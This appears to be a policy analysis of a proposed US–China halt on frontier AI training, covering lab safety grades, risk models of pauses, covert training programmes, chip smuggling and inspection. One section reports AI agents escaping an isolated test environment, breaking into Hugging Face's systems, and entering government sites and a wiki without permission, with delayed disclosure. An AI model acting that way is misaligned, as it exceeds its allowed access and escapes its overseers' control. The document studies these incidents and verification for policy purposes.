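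These grades partly measure openness. Information sharing is one of the six areas the experts graded, and only five of the companies answered the institute's questionnaire, of which only Zhipu is Chinese. A careful company that published little would score badly. The rankings below the top three also change between editions. Fortune (2025) reported that in the previous edition xAI came fourth and all five lower companies got a D or D−. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) nevertheless found the same large gap between the top three and the rest, so the gap is probably real.

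Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, a difference that does not depend on the graders' judgement. Such a framework sets out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. The experts attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation and described their reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks.

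*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of compulsory model registration and testing that Chinese regulators have built over four years. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls China's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. The rules began as a way to control information online, and regulators have since extended them to labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, in an early form, AI agents. Research on frontier safety, such as tests of whether a model can evade its operator's control, is newer in China than in the United States. Chinese companies are therefore under more legal supervision than American ones, but that supervision has mostly concerned dangers outside frontier safety.

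Chinese policy may also loosen as Chinese companies succeed. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), after the release of DeepSeek-R1 gave China's leaders new confidence, they encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure, but also promised better AI laws. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who formerly led US policy on AI and China, expects that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith. Sheehan thinks officials can learn a good deal from talks without trusting the other side, because a detailed conversation soon reveals whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk.

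The laboratories most likely to comply with a halt have serious failings. None scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached their danger thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, and the experts could not tell who at DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders, told the Future of Life Institute that companies are now planning to release even demonstrably unsafe systems.

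Some companies explained their weaker safety promises by pointing to competitors, which suggests that a developer's care depends partly on competitive pressure. If American developers stopped, a Chinese laboratory might therefore take more time over safety, or it might hurry to use the opportunity. Sheehan notes that leaders on each side tend to assume the other is racing recklessly when they know nothing about its safeguards. A halt that the other side could verify might reduce that fear, but a halt it suspected was a cover for continued training would not.

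On this evidence, it is roughly right that the developers who carried on would be less careful if the best American laboratories halted voluntarily, and probably right if China ignored an American halt. But the difference is between a grade of C and a D−, and nobody has shown how much that changes the chance of catastrophe.

### A secret state programme

Outsiders could not assess a government's secret programme, so any comparison with a commercial laboratory has to rest on incentives. A state programme would have some advantages, since it would have no customers to satisfy. It would probably also keep its model from the public, so criminals could not misuse it unless someone stole it. A government has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control, and it would suffer far more of the harm from an accident than a company would.

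A hidden programme would lose many of the checks behind commercial laboratories' better grades. OpenAI scored best on risk assessment partly because it works with a variety of outside testers, whom such a programme could not use. The programme's staff could not openly consult safety researchers elsewhere or warn the public. If the programme were breaking an agreement, every extra month would add to the risk of discovery, so managers would want to finish quickly, and using scarce chips for safety work would slow them down.

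A secret programme would also use its strongest models internally, which commercial laboratories already handle badly. The Future of Life Institute's experts urged OpenAI to assess the dangers of internal use before it uses a model widely within the company. A state programme would therefore probably carry less risk of public misuse but more risk of losing control of its models. The risk of losing control would be lower for a programme that only copied released models, whose dangers others had already studied.

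### Whether a rival's progress raises the total risk

Gan puts numbers on this question, using the model of the 18-month period that ends when AI surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or loss of control, and each country has its own monthly risk of causing one:

*monthly risk = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)*

Here *h* is the danger of using a model of the current capability, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise as models become more capable. A year of ordinary safety research cuts the risk at every later capability level by 64 per cent. On Gan's equations, the cut is almost 90 per cent if the leader pauses and moves all its research chips to safety.

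Gan sets the leader's own risk at full speed to 75 per cent, a judgement from the AI Futures Project that Gan treats as the top of a range. Gan assumes that the rival is less careful, gaining safety knowledge at half the leader's ordinary rate. In the main version of the model, all danger ends when the first country reaches the end of the period.

| What the leader does while the rival races | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the rival | Chance if both run to the end |
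|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with research chips moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all chips serving customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Keeps its pace but moves chips from customers to safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Uses 5% of its compute for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Uses 0.85% for research and 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
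| Slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Does its research with an older model | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The 12-month pause lowers the total risk from 80 to 29 per cent, even though the less careful rival catches up just as the pause ends. Most of the risk in the race came from the leader, and the pause gives the leader time to reduce it. The leader also has four times as many chips when it resumes as when it stopped, so it still finishes first, in about month 23 instead of month 18. Most of the benefit depends on using the pause for safety work. If the leader uses its chips to serve customers instead, the risk falls only to 71 per cent.

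If the rival pauses for the same 12 months, the risk falls to 27 per cent, only two points lower. But a mutual pause can safely last longer than the rival would need to catch up. If both sides comply, the risk falls to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36.

The critics' third claim is much stronger against a long slowdown. A leader that uses only 0.85 per cent of its compute for research keeps its lead, and its own contribution to the risk falls to 4 per cent. But it needs 47 months to finish, and the rival, which knows less about safety, spends that time developing dangerous models. The rival's contribution rises to 64 per cent even though it never takes the lead, so a leader that slows down without losing its lead is not necessarily safe.

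Some domestic rules do even worse. If the leader had no rival, a ceiling on monthly risk would lower its own chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and a rule that research must use older models would lower it to 68 per cent. With a rival racing, the same rules raise the world's risk to 97 and 87 per cent. At full speed, three-quarters of the leader's risk comes in the last three months, when models are most capable. Both rules slow the leader mainly in that stage, so it spends longer at the most dangerous levels while the rival catches up. Fixing the share of compute that goes to research spreads the delay over the whole period, which is why the 5 per cent rule does better.

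These results depend most on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Gan suggests that it might do so through some defensive intervention, but acknowledges that this is an assumption. If the leader cannot or will not stop the rival's programme, the danger continues until both have finished. The 12-month pause then lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent, and a 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79 per cent rather than 7 per cent. The assumption is demanding when the rival is a nuclear power, and the model leaves out the risk that the intervention starts a war.

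Without that assumption, how careful the rival is matters a great deal. If the rival learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after the leader's pause would be 62 per cent instead of 94. If it still learned more slowly but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 per cent. In a race, either change lowers the risk only to 94 per cent. So a halted leader that cannot stop a less careful rival could still reduce the danger considerably by sharing its safety research, provided the rival used it.

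The size of the benefit also depends on how quickly AI advances. If the period lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best unilateral pause would leave the risk at 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in a race. These figures leave out Leicht's main fear, because in the model, a safe finish by either country is equally good. Someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would itself be a disaster would have to add that risk separately, and it would count most against the plans that let the rival come closest.

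## How the risk of detection limits secret training

A government that trains AI models in secret can speed up its research by using more chips, but more chips also give other governments more to find. At a research elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research, yet the government has to buy, house and power four times as many. Beyond a certain size, a larger programme would probably achieve less, because inspectors would end it sooner.

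### What gives a hidden programme away

Chip records are the most direct evidence, because few companies make AI chips and the records start at their factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would make chip factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspections, and nobody could resell chips without permission. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. An inspector could then compare the chips a company bought with the chips on its premises.

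Investigators already compare chip imports with the chips found on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved that the rest went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some chip shipments that they were already investigating, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

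Electricity use and buildings are the best signs of a large secret programme. Running 500,000 H100-equivalents would take more than half a gigawatt at the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, although newer chips would need less.

Whistleblowers matter most for detecting a secret programme when it is too small to show up in power use. It still needs researchers, engineers and managers, any of whom could expose it. Staff numbers grow more slowly than chip numbers, so a small programme has more potential whistleblowers per chip.

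Inspections let governments check declared sites and investigate suspicions about other sites. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement, but expected severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A halt on large training runs mostly avoids that resistance, except where governments keep chips at military sites.

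### How much a state could hide

In a supplement to the AI 2040 scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates how much AI compute China could secretly divert if it started a year before the deal and ran the effort competently, and if the United States carried out Plan A's policies competently. When the deal began, China would secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

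In the scenario, the covert programme has about 500,000 of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The table converts these figures into research speed using the formula for leaked programmes, with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Speed compared with the world's old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 200,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
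| Scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 5% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 9% |
| High end | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 12% |

About half of the scenario's 200 million chips would otherwise go to AI research. If the covert programme used all its chips for research, it would have 0.5 per cent of the world's research compute and progress at about 7 per cent of the 2029 pace. Over the 11 years to 2040, it would make about as much progress as nine months of research at the 2029 pace, assuming nobody found it, its stock of chips never grew and it learned nothing from others.

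The programme would be slow compared with the rest of the world, but it would still have about 30 times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. In about half an hour, it could perform the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft allows for a whole training run. A cheater needs less further progress when a halt begins late. In the scenario, the deal therefore starts a year before AI can automate coding, and covert programmes would be much more worrying if it started later.

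Outside help is harder to control, because Plan A makes all AI research public and a covert programme can read it. The AI Futures Project would therefore limit progress in algorithms and let capability grow mainly through more compute, which a covert programme cannot download. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large libraries of training tasks and methods that work only at scale. This makes growth in the declared chip stock part of the defence against covert programmes. If governments dismantled the chip industry instead, 100,000 hidden chips would give a much larger advantage.

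The supplement's range applies to the start of the deal and doesn't account for the chance of finding the programme later. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a reader, thought inspectors would very likely detect a programme of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but was more confident in what better technology could do. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert programme exists, because they have lie detectors and can check what a data centre is running without exposing its owner's secrets. These are judgements, since no government has run an inspection system of this kind.

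### What weaker controls have missed

Inspectors have much less access under American chip export controls, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time, more than twice the top of the supplement's range. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were newer models.

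Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted from legal channels. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch AI lowered the alleged total to account for errors and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

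The second method estimates sales by vendors inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each sold, then added a margin for buyers who arranged their own imports. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors. The result was about 700,000, which agrees fairly well with the first method, though both rest on scattered reporting.

The first estimate depends most on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, with a plausible range from 10 per cent to at least 60. Nobody has measured this rate, and Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects detection to be easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals. Uncovering past deals helps prosecutors, but during a halt a government might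 learn about the chips only after a training run had finished.

Larger purchases draw more attention. One order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still includes those chips in its total.

The smuggling figure is not an estimate of how large a secret programme could become. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and selling them is legal inside China. If China joined a halt, inspectors would enter the country and Beijing would have a reason to stop the trade. If China stayed out, it would have no need to hide its training, and smuggled chips would add to the compute it used openly.

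### The best size for a cheater

A simple model shows how detection limits the size of a secret programme. Let *s* be the programme's share of world compute and *T* the length of the halt in months. Suppose inspectors find the programme at a monthly rate of *m* × *s*, so that doubling its size doubles the rate. Until then it works at the square root of *s*, and when inspectors find it, it stops but keeps what it has learned. On average its progress over the whole halt is:

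*expected progress = √s × (1 − exp(−m × s × T)) / (m × s)*

The first factor is the programme's speed, and the second is the average time it runs. The term exp(−*m* × *s* × *T*) is the chance that inspectors never find it.

The table assumes a five-year halt and monitoring that would take 12 months on average to find a programme with 1 per cent of world compute. That detection rate is invented for illustration. The last column gives progress in months at the world's pace before the halt.

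| Share of world compute | Speed | Chance that inspectors find it within five years | Average time it runs | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 22% | 53 months | 1.2 months |
| 0.1% | 3% | 39% | 47 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.25% | 5% | 71% | 34 months | 1.7 months |
| 1% | 10% | 99% | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 5% | 22% | almost 100% | 2 months | 0.5 months |

The best size for a cheater's programme is just above 0.25 per cent, where the chance of discovery is about 72 per cent. That size matches the scenario's 500,000 chips only because of the monitoring rate chosen here, but the 72 per cent does not depend on that rate. If inspectors monitor four times as closely, the cheater does best with a programme a quarter of the size, which keeps the chance of discovery at 72 per cent but halves expected progress to about 0.9 months. Better monitoring therefore helps mainly by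 forcing cheaters to stay small, so a government may be slowing them down even if it catches no more of them than before.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Elasticity.** At 0.3, the cheater's best size gives a 49 per cent chance of discovery, and at 0.7 it gives 87 per cent. At 1, bigger is always better, because speed grows as fast as risk.
- **What the cheater keeps.** If discovery wiped out everything the programme had learned, the best size would carry only a 39 per cent chance of discovery.
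- **How detection grows with size.** Very large sites may stand out more than in proportion to their chips. Staff numbers, by contrast, grow more slowly than chips, which would make large programmes relatively safer than the model implies.
- **The baseline.** The speeds are relative to the whole world's research, and would be about three times as high relative to a single leading company.

A cheater may care less about average progress than about reaching a particular dangerous capability. If that capability is *G* months of ordinary progress away, the cheater's safest plan is to run the smallest programme that can reach it before the halt ends, which has a share of (*G*/*T*)². If that programme kept running even after being found, inspectors would find it an average of *m* × *G*²/*T* times over the whole halt.

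With the monitoring in the table, a cheater six months from the capability needs 1 per cent of world compute to reach it in five years, and inspectors almost certainly find the programme first. A cheater three months away needs only 0.25 per cent and has a 29 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Halving the distance cuts the exposure to detection to a quarter, so the same inspectors are much more effective if the halt begins well before dangerous capability. A longer halt helps cheaters a little, raising the chance of covering six months' progress undetected from under 1 per cent over five years to about 8 per cent over ten.

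### How long the other side has to respond

The cheater in this model fears discovery only because it ends the programme. A government would also weigh what it would lose if the agreement collapsed. Gan models this as a game in which two countries agree to a halt and each then decides whether to advance in secret. If one does, the other can respond by restarting its own development, but it must detect the advance and respond before the advance becomes decisive. The time it has to do so is the response window. When the follower cheats, Gan takes this window to be the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

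Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly without a timely response gets 3.2. If *p* is the chance that the other side finds out in time, cheating and complying are equally attractive when:

*(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5*

This gives a *p* of about 32 per cent. With a response window of 12 months, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to uncover a secret advance is enough to make cheating unattractive. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but the reasoning holds whenever a country loses much more from a renewed race than it would gain from a successful breakout.

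A 32 per cent chance of detection deters only a government that calculates in this way. If a government cheats anyway, its breakout succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which neither side would pay for in Gan's example. Each country gains 1.5 from an agreement compared with a race, so it won't spend more than that on verification. That limits monitoring to about 1.7 times the level needed for deterrence at the start. Even at that level, inspectors would have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breakout in time.

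### Why an agreement weakens with age

The response window shrinks as the halt goes on, because the halt freezes capability but not the supply of chips. If compute doubles every six months, a follower that cheats after two years starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but with 16 times as many chips. The table follows Gan's example, and its last column shows how a fixed level of monitoring loses its effect.

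| Months into the halt | Response window | Monitoring needed to deter, compared with the start | Chance of timely detection if monitoring stays at its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.0× | 32% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.2× | 28% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.4× | 24% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.7× | 20% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 2.1× | 17% |

By month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs as much as either country gains from the agreement. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for it, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed. The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

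These numbers are a reason to limit chip production as well as training. In Gan's equation, a follower whose research capacity stopped growing would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it started, so the window would not shrink. Gan also suggests extending an agreement by having both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, which would make cooperation more valuable and sustain it until month 25.5. Gan's other suggestions are to tighten detection standards over time or schedule the restart earlier. Harack argues that research and policy work now, before any agreement exists, could reduce the cost of verification later.

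An agreement between near equals ends earlier, because a follower that relies less on copying the leader catches up sooner. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts until month 8.0 if diffusion supplies 61 per cent of the follower's progress, and until month 2.5 if it supplies 41 per cent. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. When two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement works only if a short lead is not decisive. If winning takes a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

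Gan's cheater is also much larger than a typical covert programme because it secretly restarts its whole national research effort, which inspectors counting chips would have a good chance of noticing. Under Gan's equations, a programme with 1 per cent of the follower's research compute would need about 25 months to catch up, which roughly doubles the response window. But if the detection rate is proportional to size, inspectors would find this programme at only a hundredth of the rate for Gan's cheater.

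Deterrence is therefore weakest against small programmes, but they also have less to gain. In Gan's model, a small programme that caught up with the leader would have nobody left to copy, and would then advance at only about 1 per cent of the leader's full speed. Gan's equations probably overstate its progress before that point too, because they assume that copying is equally fast however few chips the copier has.

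### When detection brings no response

Finding a secret programme achieves little unless another government acts on the finding. An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. In Gan's example, delay in the last of these shortens the agreement. It lasts until month 18.9 if the leader can restart without delay after a finding, month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and month 10.9 if it takes two.

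Governments sometimes find a breach and tolerate it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tougher policies towards China, reports that new guidance from the US Commerce Department lets companies that bought restricted computing equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. The guidance did not mention any new enforcement.

In the simple model of how large a secret programme a cheater would choose, failing to act on detected cheating has the same effect as weaker monitoring. If only a quarter of findings led anyone to stop the programme, the cheater would choose one four times as large and could expect about 3.4 months of progress instead of 1.7. If nobody ever acted, a cheater would have no reason to keep the programme small. In Gan's example, acting on only half the findings would double the monitoring needed, and the two countries would not agree to a halt.

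Evidence is also rarely as clear as these models assume. Gan treats every finding as true and public. The AI Futures Project estimates a range for how much compute China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, so the United States might suspect a programme of that size and still hesitate to act. Acting on weak evidence is risky because a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

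The threat to restart development may not be believable either. It deters cheating only if the halted country would rather race than wait while its rival advances, and the more likely that country thinks a race is to end in catastrophe, the more it may prefer to wait and the less believable its threat becomes. Gan finds that at the model's odds of catastrophe, 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent under a three-year mutual halt, the leader would not restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less dangerous and the threat becomes credible, but the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

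A response other than racing would avoid this problem. Under Plan A, chips in registered data centres would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt their work, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Shutting down a cheater's declared chips would not stop its hidden ones, but the cheater would lose more if it were discovered. In Gan's game, if discovery left the cheater with a payoff of zero instead of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough to deter it. Governments could also threaten to sabotage the hidden programme or attack its buildings, at the risk of starting a war.

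## What outsiders can no longer see during a halt

Inspectors who find a hidden data centre can count its chips but cannot tell from the count how capable its models are. Nearly all the ways outsiders now learn about a model's capability depend on its developer wanting customers.

### Where knowledge of frontier models comes from

| Source | What outsiders learn from it | If the best model is in a secret programme | If an open rival outside the halt has the best model |
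|---|---|---|---|
| System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models | The developer's own test results and safeguards | Lost | Survives if the rival chooses to write them |
| Outside evaluators | Independent test results, sometimes for unreleased models | Lost | Survives for released models only |
| Public access | What users find the model can do | Lost | Survives while the rival sells or publishes its models |
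| Published research | How developers improve their models | Lost | Survives in part |
| Incident reports | What goes wrong in training and use | Lost, unless the damage reaches other people's systems | Survives in part |

The AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 transparency plan* ranks public access to models as perhaps the most important form of openness, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading its test results. The 2026 estimates of China's lag also relied on public access, since the testers ran models that Chinese companies had released.

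AI companies already publish less of their research than they used to. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020. Companies now disclose little of this information, and what they do disclose is mostly voluntary.

An open rival might also become more secretive once it passed the frozen frontier. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also said that sales revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting push laboratories towards openness. A company outside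 the halt would face all three pressures, but a covert state programme would face only leaks.

### How the loss affects decisions

Without access to the most capable models, outside testers could not warn anyone about new dangerous abilities. They could still study the models that existed when the halt began, so governments could prepare for dangers up to that level. Governments might first learn of an ability beyond that level when somebody used it.

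The parties would also struggle to estimate how far leakers had got. Suppose inspectors knew that a hidden programme had exactly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the world's compute. Over a three-year halt, it would make about six months of ordinary progress at a research elasticity of 0.3, two months at 0.5, and three days at 1. If inspectors knew only that its share lay in the AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, its progress could be anywhere from one day to ten months across the same elasticities. These figures leave out anything the programme copied. A government could narrow the range for an ordinary company by testing its latest model, which it could not do with a hidden programme.

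The parties need that estimate to decide whether to extend the halt. If dangerous capability was six months away when the halt began, the low figures are a reason to extend it, while the high ones mean that a leaker may already have that capability. If the parties ended the halt because of the high figures and the low ones were right, they would restart a race needlessly.

Inspections that find nothing would reassure governments only slowly. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival runs a programme of this size, and inspectors would need four years on average to find it. If they find nothing, the government's estimate should fall only to 16 per cent after one year and to about 7 per cent after five.

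Rumours would therefore have more influence. Qian argues that American anxiety about China is already based more on psychology than on measurement. People keep asking whether China has a secret advantage that capability tests miss, and they seize on evidence that seems to confirm it. During a halt, no test could show whether secret work had produced such an advantage. A government might also break the halt without believing a rumour itself, if it thought its rival believed a similar one and was about to restart. Chinese officials would have grounds to suspect a secret American advantage, because American companies would enter the halt with strong unreleased models.

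### How much is hidden already

Frontier developers already do much of their most advanced work out of public sight. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), the main cause was a research model that the company used only internally.

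Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells tests for deceptive behaviour in models, so it has a financial interest in this argument, but the July case supports it.

OpenAI also disclosed several incidents late in 2026:

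- **Australia.** An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal without permission in June. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, according to a Russian-language report, The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.
- **The German wiki.** OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki for software developers. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.
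- **American government sites.** Agents interacted with several federal websites in unexpected ways over the summer, which became public on 25 September. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported that this happened without the company's knowledge.

The law did not clearly require faster disclosure in the wiki case. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit clearly into either category. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation.

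The public would therefore lose less knowledge in a halt than a comparison with full openness suggests. However, the existing secrecy mostly lasts weeks or months, because companies want to sell the model or a weaker version of it. A covert programme could stay hidden for as long as the halt lasted.

Companies may also become more secretive without a halt. One researcher interviewed about automated research expected laboratories to train large models, never release them, and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. If that becomes normal, the public will lose direct access to the best models anyway. Regulators might still see them, but Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure over public reporting.

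The same incidents suggest that outsiders might detect a secret programme. They could investigate the wiki and the government websites because the agents had left traces on other people's systems. A careful covert programme would keep its models offline, but OpenAI also meant to isolate its models in July. Tracing the activity to its source would be harder than detecting it. According to The Insider, the evaluator Transluce found more suspicious activity on American government sites that it could not firmly link to OpenAI.

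### What inspections would add

Governments could see more of the declared industry during an inspected halt than they do now. A chip register would replace outside estimates of each company's chips with counts that inspectors had checked on site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could also check what the chips are doing. A data centre would record every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample in a data centre both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that any unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

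A low training limit makes verification very demanding. A run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time at full speed. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator could hide such a run in 0.03 per cent of them. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a run of that size would take about 3 per cent. Scher and Thiergart expect most of their proposed methods to need years of development, though they think physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

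Capability is harder to verify than chip use. Inspectors must be sure that the model they test is the one the developer uses, and the test must not expose either side's secrets. Secure chips that run only code approved by both governments could help, but existing ones may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluation is still immature, so even a perfectly secure test might miss a dangerous ability.

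During a halt, outsiders would find it harder to judge how capable undeclared models are, even as inspectors got better at finding the chips used to train them. Without a halt, the leading companies keep releasing stronger models. A hidden programme with far fewer chips is probably behind them, so the best public models, plus a few months of progress to allow for unreleased ones, give a rough upper limit on what anybody has. A halt freezes the public frontier, so a hidden programme could pass it after a few years, and outsiders would then have no upper limit.

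### Openness about research

The AI 2040 supplement compares four ways of arranging openness under a deal between the United States and China:

1. **Total research transparency.** Developers publish nearly all code, methods and experiments. Model weights and some training data stay secret, and anybody can buy computing time at the research sites to run experiments on unfinished models.
2. **Filtered transparency.** Researchers and chips sit inside a secure boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors' reports leave only after both sides approve them, possibly with parts removed.
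3. **Algorithmic security.** Researchers and auditors live on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside. Only finished models leave, for use in other data centres.
4. **A shutdown.** The parties ban research that needs a lot of compute, so there is little research to monitor.

The supplement also estimates how much of the progress in methods would leak under each arrangement. The last two columns below use those estimates to show how far leaked methods alone would cut the compute a hidden programme needs over five years, depending on how fast declared researchers improve their methods.

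| Arrangement | Progress leaked | Cut if methods improve 3× a year | Cut if methods improve 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 40× | 4× |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13× | 2.6× |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2× | 1.3× |

The AI Futures Project calls the leak estimates very rough and invites security experts to improve them. By these estimates, halving the yearly improvement in methods helps more than replacing total openness with filtered reports. This supports the group's plan to limit new methods rather than try to keep them secret.

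The group prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert programmes. Under filtered transparency, governments would depend on a small circle of experts, many of them employed by the regulated companies. With public records, outside scientists could find mistakes in a developer's safety case, and a cheater at a declared site could not predict who would examine its logs. The group acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them publicly. It also expects leading companies and much of the American government to oppose the idea.

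This plan partly solves the problem of the missing upper limit, although openness cannot reveal work at undeclared sites. After the scenario's initial halt, declared developers continue to advance slowly in public. As long as they advance faster than a covert programme could, outsiders can still assume that the public frontier is ahead.

### Inspected sites and whistleblowers

Filtered transparency amounts to licensing and inspecting research sites, and companies tried milder versions in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each company could redact its non-public information or leave the project without public notice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun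 to receive access similar to an employee's.

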